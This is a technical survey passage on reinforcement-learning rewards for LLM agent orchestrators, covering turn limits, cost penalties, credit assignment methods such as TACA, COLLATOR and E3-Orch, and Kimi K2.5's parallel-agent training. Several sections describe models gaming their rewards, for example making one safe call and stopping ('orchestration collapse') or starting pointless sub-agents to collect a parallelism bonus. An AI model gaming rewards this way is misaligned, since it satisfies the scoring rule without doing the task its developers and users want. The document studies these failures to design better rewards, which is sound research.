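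Ignoring unfinished runs during training leaves a model unprepared for the limits it will face in use. *AdaTurn* (2026) instead makes the model answer when its turns run out and trains it on that answer. Every version of this method beat Mini-o3 with a four-turn limit. The improvements largely persisted at 32 turns, so the model could learn to stop on demand without giving up longer runs.

### Raising or varying the turn limit

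Some researchers change the limit during training. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained agents to search for information. With a fixed limit of ten turns, reward rose quickly and then collapsed. With a limit of five, training was stable but reward levelled off. They therefore started with a low limit and raised it in stages, so that the model learned basic skills before it attempted longer runs. Reward rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with either fixed limit.

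The test results are less clear. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the staged limit raised the score from 34.00% to 38.25% on search questions, from 22% to 26% on website tasks and from 89% to 91% on a crafting game. The search gain amounts to 17 more correct answers out of 400. Of these, 14 came from the three datasets made up mostly of single-fact questions, so the gain is poor evidence that the model learned longer workflows. With the staged limit, the model solved only two more website tasks and two more game tasks.

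A low limit early in training may also teach a model to answer early if unfinished runs count as failures. Lai and colleagues, who ignored such runs, compared fixed limits of six and twelve turns. Training with the higher limit was slower at first but reached better accuracy, without the collapse that Xi and colleagues saw at ten turns. Lai and colleagues' model, Mini-o3, had also learned from example rollouts before reinforcement learning, which may have prepared it better for long runs.

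In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) train models with BudgetMix, which sets a random limit for each question, between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt states the limit and how many turns remain. The researchers tested BudgetMix on code, tool use, database queries and a simple navigation game, measuring how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded. It scored 7.5 points higher than training at the full limit when the test allowed a quarter of the turns, 5.3 points higher at half and 4.0 at three quarters. When the test allowed all the turns, it was slightly ahead on average.

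BudgetMix gives zero reward to runs that exceed the limit, like the scoring rule that led early versions of Mini-o3 to answer prematurely. The difference is probably that BudgetMix varies the limit and gives it to the model. The model can then learn to use few turns when they are scarce and more when they are available, instead of learning one short routine for every case.

In the same study, reinforcement learning didn't always favour short runs. With a generous turn limit and no cost penalty, ordinary training made models better at recovering from mistakes, but they sometimes did worse than the untrained model when turns were scarce. On the coding task with a quarter of the turns, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% before training, 31.5% after ordinary GRPO and 45.5% after GRPO with BudgetMix. These tasks give feedback at each turn, so a second attempt is often useful. Continuing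 helps less on tasks where one call is usually enough.

### Toggle

Developers can also limit token use only on questions the model already answers well enough. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a method called Toggle, which alternates between two phases of training. In the limited phase, if the model's average accuracy on a question has reached a threshold, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget for that question. In the free phase, the model can use as many tokens as the system allows.

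For each question, the team set the budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's own correct answers at the start of training, then kept it fixed. They introduced the free phases because models trained under rigid budgets kept cutting their reasoning short and became unable to benefit from extra tokens later.

Toggle shortened the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. When trained only on mathematics and programming, the model also used fewer tokens on science and general-knowledge questions.

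The accuracy threshold helps with strategies that need practice, since it postpones cost pressure until the model can solve the question reliably. The training method in *Kimi K2.5* also subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so λ doesn't cancel. But the published comparison of models with and without Toggle doesn't show whether the threshold or the free phases matter more. It also measures tokens, which an orchestrator can save by writing less around each call without changing its workflow.

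For orchestrators that run sub-agents, *Kimi K2.5* limits critical steps instead of total steps, so parallel branches use up the limit more slowly.

### Users do pay for calls

Removing all cost pressure would be a mistake, because extra calls take users' time and money. In the reward formula, λ and K together set how much a correct answer is worth. With K = 10 and λ = 1, a success is worth ten units of cost. The complex strategy in the example adds two units of cost and raises the success rate by 0.08, which is worth only 0.8 units, so a user with those preferences should want the simple pipeline. At λ = 0.2, a success is worth 50 units and the same improvement is worth four, which is more than the extra calls add in cost.

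xRouter's reward is too lenient on failed attempts. It subtracts the cost of calls only when the answer is correct, although users pay for failed attempts too. The router can therefore call the most expensive model repeatedly on a question it almost never gets right and lose little reward.

Many tool calls also contribute nothing. Peng and colleagues checked whether each zoom by visual agents made the correct answer more likely than answering immediately, and whether the real crop helped more than random patches of the same image. Before reinforcement learning, only 10% to 12% of their own model's zooms passed both tests. They then rewarded zooms that passed and penalized the rest, keeping the penalty small enough that a correct answer always earned more than a wrong one.

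On three benchmarks, the resulting model scored 6.3 to 9.4 points higher than one trained only on final answers. It made almost as many calls, 1.78 per question compared with 1.84, so the gain came from better calls rather than fewer. The method changes both the reward and the way GRPO normalises it, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects. It also requires a known correct answer and a harmless substitute for the tool's output. A random patch can replace a crop, but another model's reply has no equally obvious substitute.

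Chang and colleagues take a similar approach to reasoning text. On a set of mathematics problems, a small reasoning model's final answer matched its first complete answer about 96% of the time, but the model often kept checking it. They penalised only the text after the answer had settled. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote 56.7% less and became more accurate. Training could penalise an orchestrator for repeated checks that never change its answer, but not for the search that found the answer.

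The right cost penalty also depends on the user and the task. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a single formula cannot capture this, since people may accept high costs for one kind of question and not for another. Each xRouter model was trained with one fixed λ, so changing the trade-off means training another router. Varying λ during training and stating its current value in the prompt, as BudgetMix does with turn limits, might let one router serve users who want different trade-offs.

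## How one final reward misjudges the steps of a long run

Cost penalties and step limits change how much reward a whole run earns. A separate problem is that an outcome reward gives all the steps in a run a single score. Suppose an orchestrator makes five sensible calls on the electricity question: two searches, an extraction, a second extraction by a stronger model and a follow-up search. In its sixth and last step, it swaps the two countries when writing the comparison, so the checker gives 0. If three of the eight rollouts in the group succeed, each failure has an advantage of −0.77. Every token in a failed run shares this value, so the update discourages the five good calls as strongly as the mistake.

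Over many rollouts, such errors should cancel out and training should reinforce good calls, because they lead to success more often than the alternatives at the same point. But training samples only a few rollouts per question, an orchestrator makes many decisions in each one, and some training methods give long rollouts more weight than short ones.

### When failed runs contain more calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* analyses a training run that went wrong in this way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a tool for running Python code, using a multi-turn version of GRPO and a reward for the final answer. Accuracy on separate problems peaked at 39.0% after 200 steps and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% that a reference model scored without tools.

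| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a tool call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct rollout | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect rollout | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The model kept using its tool. Its code failed more often, and it made more calls in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer. Many of these calls were retries. At step 500, the model called the tool again in the next turn 12% of the time when its first piece of code ran, and 89% of the time when it failed.

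The training method counts each rollout's reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. If the correct rollouts have M⁺ turns in total and the incorrect ones have M⁻, the advantages are

A⁺ = √(M⁻ / M⁺) and A⁻ = −√(M⁺ / M⁻)

Adding up the advantages of all tokens that belong to tool calls gives

total tool credit = √(M⁺M⁻) × (t⁺ − t⁻)

where t⁺ and t⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect rollouts. The total is negative whenever incorrect rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most rollouts are correct.

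In an invented example, four correct rollouts each make one call and then answer, while four incorrect ones each make three calls and then answer. Each turn has 200 tokens, and each call takes up 50 of them. Counting each rollout's reward once per turn gives 8 correct turns and 16 incorrect ones, so the advantages are +1.414 and −0.707. The correct rollouts contain 200 tool-call tokens and the incorrect ones 600, so the advantages summed over these tokens come to about −141. Counting rewards by turn makes the total less negative, since ordinary GRPO advantages of +1 and −1 would give −400.

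The result also depends on how training averages over tokens. The method gives every token equal weight, as DAPO does, so an 800-token failure counts twice as much as a 400-token success. If each rollout had equal weight instead, the credit for tool calls would depend on their share of the rollout's tokens, which is 12.5% for a success and 18.75% for a failure. The credit would then be positive, since 0.125 × 1.414 is more than 0.1875 × 0.707. In the 500 real batches, tool credit was negative in 80.8% with equal weight per token and in 8.2% with equal weight per rollout. DAPO's correction for length therefore has a drawback here, because it gives long failures more influence.

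A negative total does not prove that training makes calls rarer. If retrying and giving up after a failed execution both usually end in a wrong answer, training discourages whichever one the model tried. These effects largely cancel, because making one option less likely makes the other more likely. In this run, the share of rollouts with a tool call rose slightly. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because during the first 200 steps correct and incorrect rollouts contained almost the same number of calls, and the gap in tool-call tokens per turn was only a fifth of its later size. The imbalance may have worsened a decline that began for another reason.

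Better evidence comes from removing the negative credit and checking whether training improves. The researchers' correction, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. The first averages the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group. If the average is negative, it raises each of those advantages by the same amount, enough to bring the average to zero. In the invented group, the average is −0.177, so the advantages of tool-call tokens rise from +1.414 to +1.591 in correct rollouts and from −0.707 to −0.530 in incorrect ones. Training still discourages calls in failed rollouts, but less strongly.

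The second part compares rollouts that used the tool with rollouts that answered the same question directly. Training favours the marker that opens a tool call if the tool rollouts had the higher average reward, and favours answering if the direct ones did. Unlike the flat bonus for zooming that Kim and colleagues tried, this comparison can discourage tool use as well as encourage it. It has no effect when all rollouts in a group made the same choice, so it can't get the model to resume using a tool it has stopped trying. The third part stores calls from correct rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them.

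The figures below are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | With TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6% | 15.2% |

Removing the first part from the 1.5B model's training lowered its score by 3.0 points, which supports the claim that negative tool credit does harm. But removing the stored calls, a form of supervised training that leaves the credit unchanged, lowered the score just as much. The researchers used one training seed, so they can't say how much of these differences is due to chance. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, TACA raised the success rate from 56.8% to 67.2%. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same state, reached 65.0%.

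### Many decisions sharing one score

An orchestrator with sub-agents has even more steps to credit. Zhang observes informally that when many decisions in such a system share one final reward equally, the effect of any single decision becomes harder to distinguish from the noise of the others.

Zhang doesn't specify how fast the training signal for each decision weakens as a run includes more decisions, but *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a rate for a simple case. If K independent decisions contribute equally to the score, the signal-to-noise ratio for each is 1/√K of what it would be if training scored that decision alone. With 100 decisions, the ratio is a tenth as large, so training needs about 100 times as many rollouts for an equally clear estimate. Real decisions are rarely independent or equally important, but 100 is a realistic number of them. Zhang cites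 a reported maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5.

Second, final scores alone do not show whether starting a sub-agent helped. Suppose the first search returns messy data in half of all runs. With messy data, the orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time if it starts a sub-agent and 30% if it works alone. With clean data, the figures are 95% and 90%. The sub-agent helps in both situations. But if the orchestrator starts one in 80% of the messy runs and 20% of the clean ones, the runs with a sub-agent succeed 59% of the time and the runs without one succeed 78% of the time. The sub-agent looks harmful in this comparison because the orchestrator mostly uses it in messy runs, which fail more often either way.

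Trying both choices from the same point would show which is better. But ordinary rollouts seldom reach exactly the same point twice, and an orchestrator that nearly always works alone produces almost no examples of delegating.

Training the sub-agents along with the orchestrator adds another difficulty. Zhang reports that Dr. MAS, a method for training teams of agents, addresses an instability that arises when every agent uses the same group average. Suppose an orchestrator starts a sub-agent in four of eight rollouts. One of those four succeeds, as do all four rollouts without a sub-agent. Under the shared average, the sub-agent's tokens get +0.77 in its one success and −1.29 in each of its three failures. The negative total is fair for the decision to start the sub-agent, but it also penalizes the sub-agent's own work, including any sound steps. If training compares the sub-agent's rollouts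 only with each other, the values are +1.73 and −0.58, which add up to zero over the four rollouts.

Sharing weights between the orchestrator and sub-agent complicates this further, because an update meant for the sub-agent's searches also changes how the orchestrator behaves. With separate models, each update affects only the role that produced the tokens, although both roles' updates may still depend on one team score. The lazy agents described earlier shared their weights, while the role-drift system used separate models, so neither arrangement prevents agents from shifting work onto each other. Some developers avoid part of the problem by freezing the sub-agents and training only the orchestrator.

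Zhang treats richer rewards and finer credit assignment as two ways to judge the individual steps of a run. Scoring intermediate steps leaves less to infer from the final result, while a system that scores only the final result needs some way to estimate what each decision contributed.

### Rewards for partly correct sequences

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*. Their tasks require a sequence of calls to a travel-booking service, for example to find a hotel's coordinates, search for rental cars nearby and look up the price of one. To make training fast and repeatable, they stored more than 100,000 real responses from the service and used them to answer the model's calls.

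Half of the reward measures the quality of the individual calls. A call earns a third of a point each for the right function, the right kinds of arguments and the exact values. This score is then averaged with a second one, which is 1 if the call runs without an error and 0 if it fails. The other half of the reward is the share of required steps that the model carried out after the steps they depend on. Suppose a model makes the first two of three car-rental calls perfectly, but the third fails because one value is wrong, though the function and the kinds of arguments are right. The third call scores 1/3, so the average over the calls is 0.78. The steps are all in the correct order, so the other half scores 1 and the total reward is 0.89. An all-or-nothing reward would be 0, the same as for a model that failed at the first step.

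This reward scores near misses higher than complete failures, so a group of failed rollouts can still provide a training signal. GRPO still applies the combined score to every token, so all steps within a rollout get the same credit. The reward also requires a reference sequence for each task, so it teaches the model a known workflow and gives no credit for finding a better one.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on ComplexFuncBench, a set of 1,000 travel queries, and measured the share of required turns it completed before its first error. When they trained and tested the model on the same 100 queries, the score rose from 37.5% to 52.1%. When they trained it on synthetic queries and tested it on the full set, the score rose only from 34.4% to 36.4%, and with more synthetic examples per workflow it fell to 30.2%. Qwen2.5-7B improved more on the full set, from 13.4% to 25.8%. These experiments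 show that the model can learn from the reward, but they don't measure the benefit of partial credit because they don't include a comparison with an all-or-nothing reward.

Rewarding individual steps can shorten a workflow. In one ablation, Cheng and colleagues rewarded only the quality of individual calls. The calls became nearly perfect, but the model lost the ability to complete sequences, and its score on the 100 queries fell to 32.2%, below the untrained model's. They call this "orchestration collapse". It may be because the reward averages over the calls the model makes, so a model can earn full marks by making one safe call and stopping. When they rewarded only the order of steps, the model called the right functions in the right order but with poor arguments.

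### COLLATOR: changing one field of a plan

In *COLLATOR*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of individual decisions by changing them one at a time. Their orchestrator reads a question and writes a complete plan before any work begins. For each agent, the plan gives a duty, the strength of the model to use and the other agents whose results it will receive. The reward combines credit for a correct answer with a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for the number of agents, the connections between them and the length of the longest chain.

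Training starts with supervised examples and then applies GRPO to whole plans. Alongside GRPO, the system makes a copy of a plan with one field changed, runs it and computes

ΔR = reward of the original plan − reward of the changed plan

If ΔR is positive, training makes the original value of that field more likely relative to the changed one, and if ΔR is negative, less likely. Larger differences have more influence, up to a limit, and very small ones have none. The comparison does not directly update the rest of the plan. In the earlier failed run, such a comparison could show that removing the follow-up search does not help, since both versions would still end in a wrong answer and their rewards would differ only by the cost of the search.

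That last point is also a weakness, since two failures differ only in cost and the comparison favors the cheaper one. The available edits also push toward simpler plans, because the system can only delete a connection, replace a specific duty with a generic one or switch to a weaker model. A complicated feature survives if removing it loses more in accuracy than it saves in cost. But the system never tests whether a stronger model or an extra connection would have helped.

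The table gives accuracy, followed by average token use with stronger models' tokens weighted more heavily.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.9% / 1,951 | 81.7% / 1,564 | 79.5% / 1,422 |
| SFT and GRPO | 83.1% / 2,543 | 93.4% / 3,743 | 85.4% / 3,013 |
| SFT, GRPO and single-field changes | 84.3% / 2,148 | 94.3% / 3,362 | 86.2% / 2,056 |

MMLU covers many academic subjects, and the other two benchmarks contain mathematics problems. GRPO accounts for most of the accuracy gain, but it made the plans use more resources even though the reward penalized this. The single-field comparisons then cut token use by 10% to 32% and added about one point of accuracy. On AQuA, that gain amounts to two more correct answers, assuming the usual test set of 254 questions. The token savings are the clearer benefit, as expected from edits that only simplify. The comparisons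 also require extra runs during training, although the system reuses the outputs of agents that a change does not affect.

### E3-Orch: branching at decisions

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that plans in stages, whereas COLLATOR settles the whole plan in advance. The orchestrator proposes an intermediate goal, called a milestone, divides it into subtasks, assigns these to other models and reads the results before choosing the next milestone. Subtasks that don't need each other's results run at the same time. Training updates only the orchestrator.

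To judge a decision, the system returns to the point where the orchestrator made it, keeps the earlier steps, samples a new decision and runs the task to the end. It can resample either the milestone or only the plan for reaching it. For the electricity question, one branch might keep the two searches and send the extraction to a cheap model, while another keeps the same searches and uses a strong model. Unlike ordinary rollouts, these branches share the same history up to the decision being compared, so a messy search result affects both equally.

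Each decision gets a score based on all the runs that continue from it. The score is the estimated probability that the decision's success rate is higher than that of a decision with the same number of runs and no successes. One success in one run scores 0.83, two in four score 0.92, and four in four score 0.996. The score depends on the amount of evidence as well as the success rate, so two successes in four runs beat one in one. Training adds separate scores for low cost and for a well-formed plan.

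The orchestrator was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as were the models it called during training. In an ablation, the researchers replaced the branching rollouts with ordinary independent ones.

| Benchmarks | Independent rollouts | Branching rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Research questions | 10.0% | 14.2% |

Branching also reduced token use by 12% to 25% in all three groups. Replacing the probability score with a plain success rate lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.3 points, so part of the benefit depends on how the system scores the branches. Branching improved accuracy more than COLLATOR's single-field comparisons did, though on different tasks. However, every branch reruns the rest of the task, which takes a lot of compute when the decision comes early in a long run.

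### Critical-State RL: choosing which call to train

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also compare alternatives from a fixed point, but they do so before training, to find the call worth training. They observe that a mixture of successes and failures does not guarantee a useful signal. In one of their groups, the model correctly declined to act in every rollout because it lacked a tool, but the rewards still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. DAPO's dynamic sampling would keep this group because its outcomes are mixed, even though the differences in reward give no information about the decision to decline.

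Their test fixes the conversation up to a given call, samples several actions, and then repeats what follows each action several times. This splits the variation in reward *z* at a context *x* into two parts:

Var(z | x) = variance between the average rewards of different actions + average variance within each action

The model can learn which action to prefer only from the first part. If four equally likely actions have success rates of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the variance between actions is 0.25. If each action succeeds half the time, that variance is zero and no action is better than the others. Half of all rollouts succeed in both cases. The method picks the call with the largest variance between actions, provided that a local reward captures the action's effect and the model has room to improve. It then trains only that call.

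The main experiment used Gemma-4-26B-A4B and two kinds of multi-turn task from BFCL v4. In one, a tool the model needs becomes available only in the next turn, so the model must wait before calling it. In the other, the user supplies a necessary detail only in the next turn. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained on each turn separately.

| Task and trained turn | Variance between actions | Accuracy, before and after |
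|---|---|---|
| Missing tool, after it arrives | 0.027 | 14.0% to 28.3% |
| Missing tool, before it arrives | 0.010 | 14.0% to 9.5% |
| Missing detail, before it arrives | 0.036 | 43.5% to 47.3% |
| Missing detail, after it arrives | 0.000 | 43.5% to 44.5% |

The test identified the better turn in both tasks. The gain on missing tools is convincing because it is an average over four training seeds with a spread of 1.5 points. The 3.8-point gain on missing details corresponds to about eight of 200 questions, and the researchers call it directional. With only two tasks and two turns each, random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

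In a control experiment, the researchers still scored the whole run but updated the model only on particular turns, and accuracy on the missing-detail task hardly changed. Restricting the update was therefore not enough, and the model also needed a reward specific to that call. A developer has to design such a reward, which is easy for a rule such as "don't act before the detail arrives" and harder for a judgement such as whether to start a sub-agent. The right call to reward also varies by model. For Nemotron, another model they trained, the researchers chose the turn before the missing tool arrived, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

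### Higher scores and more varied orchestration

E3-Orch comes closest to showing that better credit assignment leads to richer workflows. Its orchestrator ran between 16.7% and 40.4% of its calls in parallel, depending on the benchmark, while the competing systems ran none. During training, it also raised the share of calls to the cheaper of its two models from 59% to 75% on MATH500 but lowered it from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The parallel calls may owe more to the planning format, in which the orchestrator lists subtasks and their dependencies, than to the branching rollouts. The ablation of those rollouts reports only scores and token use, so it does not show whether they increased parallel calls.

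Cheng and colleagues' results are mixed. After training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 24.4% to 43.7% on queries that required choosing between alternatives depending on a result, and from 43.2% to 54.7% on queries with a fallback plan. On queries that combined parallel requests, it fell from 21.5% to 18.1%. Each of these types makes up only 4% or 5% of the 1,000 queries. The trained model stopped after a correct call with work still to do in 12.7% of cases, down from 17.2% before training.

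TACA preserved tool use without making it more varied. With TACA, the 1.5B model kept running code during training, while the ReTool baseline used its tools less over time. Of TACA's correct rollouts, 87% used the tool, but the prompt required the model to run code at least once before answering, so this partly measures whether the model kept following that instruction. The evidence for COLLATOR is its scores, its token savings, and a few example plans with duties suited to the question. Critical-State RL taught a model to respond to changing circumstances by waiting for a tool and then using it, but the experiment measured only success on tasks built around that one pattern.

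Finer credit also does not solve the sampling problem. E3-Orch and Critical-State RL draw their alternatives from the current policy, so they will rarely include a workflow that the policy almost never produces. Editing a plan could avoid this, because the software can insert a step that the model would not have chosen. COLLATOR's edits only remove or weaken parts of a plan, but the same comparison would work for an edit that adds a second search or a stronger model. Training could then reinforce the addition whenever it increased the reward by more than its cost.

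## Rewarding parallel work

A more direct way to get an orchestrator to delegate is to add an auxiliary reward, which is an extra score for an intermediate behaviour such as starting sub-agents. This can fail, as it did with the visual agent that earned a bonus for zooming, which learned to zoom on every question and became barely more accurate. In early 2026, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, described a more careful version. The company phased out the bonus for parallel work during training and built many training tasks that one agent can hardly finish alone.

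### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* describes a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator can use tools itself or create sub-agents and give each one a task. The sub-agents work at the same time, each in its own context, and send back only their results. PARL updates only the orchestrator and runs the sub-agents from fixed, earlier checkpoints of the model, so the orchestrator reads their reports much as it would read search results.

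The Kimi team froze the sub-agents so that they wouldn't have to work out which ones deserved credit for the final result, and to avoid the instability of training both roles together. To save computing power, the team began with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones later.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

R = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The main term, r_perf, scores the final result. To counter serial collapse, in which the orchestrator retreats to working alone, r_parallel rewards it for starting sub-agents. This reward can lead to what the team calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. To counter this, r_finish rewards the share of sub-agents that complete their assigned work. The weights on these two added rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training so that the final policy is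 optimised only for the result.

An invented example shows why a temporary bonus for delegating could help. Suppose an orchestrator succeeds on 60% of tasks when it works alone and on 50% when it delegates, because it still writes vague instructions. If the reward depends only on success, training makes delegation rarer. A bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for delegating to 0.7, so the orchestrator delegates more and gets practice. If practice raises its success rate when delegating to 75%, delegation earns more reward than working alone even without the bonus. If practice raises that rate only to 55%, the orchestrator should return to working alone once the bonus drops below 0.05. In that case, a permanent bonus of 0.2 would keep it delegating and succeeding on 55% of tasks instead of 60%.

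If the developer removes the bonus too early, when delegation has reached 58%, the orchestrator goes back to working alone and never gets to 75%.

The effect of fading out the bonus also depends on how the training method scales rewards. Plain GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In groups where every rollout succeeds, this would cancel the size of the bonus, as it does with a cost penalty, so the bonus would keep its full effect until its weight reached zero. Moonshot's method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the push towards delegation shrinks along with the bonus.

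The r_finish term does little to prevent spurious parallelism, because trivial subtasks are easy to complete. An orchestrator that starts ten sub-agents to look up the capital of Spain could collect both bonuses in full. Fading out the bonuses eventually removes this incentive, but until then the orchestrator may practise the wrong kind of delegation.

Moonshot's accounts also differ on what the bonus measures. The technical report describes r_parallel as a reward for creating sub-agents but gives no formula in its main text. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page, instead lists "true parallelism achieved" and describes serial collapse as handing everything to one sub-agent. A reward for creating sub-agents would not prevent that kind of collapse, since creating the one sub-agent would earn the reward.

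### Critical steps and tasks too large for one agent

PARL limits the length of a run by its critical steps, which are the steps on the longest chain that must run in sequence. A run consists of stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of sub-agents that run in parallel. The stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes, so

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest branch)

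Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four sub-agents, which need 10, 12, 8 and 30 steps. The stage has 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, each sub-agent needs 15 steps and the stage has only 16 critical steps. Both plans take 61 steps in total, so a limit on total steps would not favor either one.

A limit on critical steps therefore favours dividing work evenly rather than using many sub-agents. Adding a fifth sub-agent to the uneven plan doesn't lower the count unless it takes over some of the 30-step branch, but it doesn't raise the count either. Ten pointless sub-agents that each stop after two steps would leave the count at 31, although users would have to pay for them.

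The Kimi team combined this limit with synthetic training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time. Some require a wide search across many independent sources, and others require several separate lines of reasoning that are combined only at the end. Others involve analyzing long documents or downloading many files. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. With a limit of 40 critical steps, for example, a single agent can't finish the 60 steps of work above, but four agents can under either plan.

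Step limits usually penalise complex workflows, but here the limit cuts off the agent that works alone. That agent gets almost no reward on a task like this, so the outcome reward favours delegation as soon as the orchestrator delegates successfully. The bonus may matter mainly at the start of training, when it makes delegation common enough for some attempts to succeed and be reinforced.

It is less clear whether the orchestrator also learned when not to delegate. Moonshot writes that PARL isn't based on the assumption that parallel work is better, but the report's main text doesn't show how often the trained model starts sub-agents on simple questions.

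### What the swarm added

*Kimi K2.5* compares the model working alone with the same model running sub-agents, a mode Moonshot calls Agent Swarm. BrowseComp consists of research questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch tasks require many separate items and are scored with F1, which balances completeness against errors. Moonshot's internal benchmark includes mass downloads, sets of more than 100 documents and texts of over 100,000 words.

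| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with context management | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Internal benchmark | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

The middle column shows the single agent with context management, which here means discarding the accumulated history when it grows too long and requires no sub-agents. This accounts for 14.3 of the 17.8 points that separate the single agent from the swarm on BrowseComp, leaving the swarm a lead of 3.5 points. Sub-agents probably help in much the same way, by keeping their search results out of the orchestrator's context. However, the swarm reached higher accuracy with far fewer critical steps than the agent that discarded its history.

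The same effect may have inflated the gain on WideSearch. According to the notes to Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, the single agent had no context management on this benchmark, and any run that exceeded its context limit counted as a failure.

The time savings are larger. The swarm needed a third of the single agent's time to reach an F1 of 30% on WideSearch, and less than a quarter to reach 70%, a speed-up of 4.5 times. The technical report describes this as execution time, while the announcement describes the same range as a reduction in critical steps that translates into time saved. If Moonshot counted steps, the savings in seconds could differ. Neither compares total token use, so users can't tell how much they would pay for the speed.

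These results show that K2.5 works better with sub-agents on such tasks, but not that PARL's reward is the reason, because both modes use the fully trained model. Sub-agents also help other models. *From Delegation to Coordination* describes the research system for which a judge rates each sub-agent's report. In that system, sub-agents raised the BrowseComp score of Qwen3.8-Max from 63.2% to 72.3% and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 67.4% to 75.3%, although neither model had been trained for the system.

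The training curves in the Kimi report show accuracy and the average amount of parallel work both rising throughout training. If parallel work kept rising after λ₁ had reached zero, this would be good evidence that the orchestrator had learned to benefit from it. But the main text doesn't give the schedule for reducing the weights or report a run without r_parallel. The bonus, the limit on critical steps and the choice of tasks all pushed the orchestrator towards parallel work, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. More parallel work also doesn't guarantee more time saved. In *SwarmBench*, K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

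### What Moonshot has disclosed since

The next version, K2.6, raises the maximum from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's announcement. A guide by the software vendor Verdent says the BrowseComp score in swarm mode improved by 7.9 points, which would bring it to 86.3. The Decoder reports a BrowseComp score of 83.2 for K2.6. If that is the score without sub-agents, the swarm's lead is about three points, close to what it was for K2.5 with context management.

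Verdent attributes the gains to further training of the same architecture and notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the changes. K2.6 therefore shows that the approach can run at a larger scale, but it provides no new evidence about the role of the bonus.

For K3, Moonshot published a 47-page technical report and the software that runs its training environments. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the company trained K3's agents in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines. The public code makes it easier for others to build a similar environment, but testing PARL would also require the exact reward and its schedule.

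Zhang's survey calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but says nobody has independently reproduced the scale the company reports. Academic researchers have published more of the missing details for smaller systems, though those systems are trained with different rewards.

### ParaManager and its reward for variety

In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that can make up to four calls at once in each of twelve rounds. It chooses among three larger models and gives them roles such as writing code or reviewing earlier reasoning. Its reward is the sum of four scores, for a correct answer, correct format, diversity and efficiency, each worth at most 1.

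The diversity score gives a run 0.5 for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and another 0.5 for using at least three different tools. Five calls over four rounds are enough for the first half, so the score requires little parallel work. But it has a large weight in the reward. If format and efficiency scores are equal, a wrong answer from a run with the full diversity score earns as much as a correct answer from a run that made one call at a time and used two tools. Moonshot faded out its bonus, but Yuan and colleagues do not describe doing so. The efficiency score penalizes excessive tool use only after the first eight units of tool cost, and most calls count for one unit or less.

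ParaManager averaged 70.5% on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and 66.5% when restricted to one call at a time. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was 82.3% with parallel calls and 76.5% with serial ones. The parallel calls took 20% less time but used 18% more tokens. A much simpler parallel method, taking the majority vote of eight answers from GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models in the pool, came fairly close to ParaManager, with an average of 66.9% over all the benchmarks.

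Yuan and colleagues also trained a version without the diversity reward. The number of different tools per run dropped quickly and stayed low, and accuracy levelled off early at a lower value. This is evidence that a bonus can prevent the narrowing seen in xRouter. However, the researchers removed both halves of the score at once and tracked the variety of tools, not the number of parallel calls, so the benefit could come entirely from the reward for using three tools.

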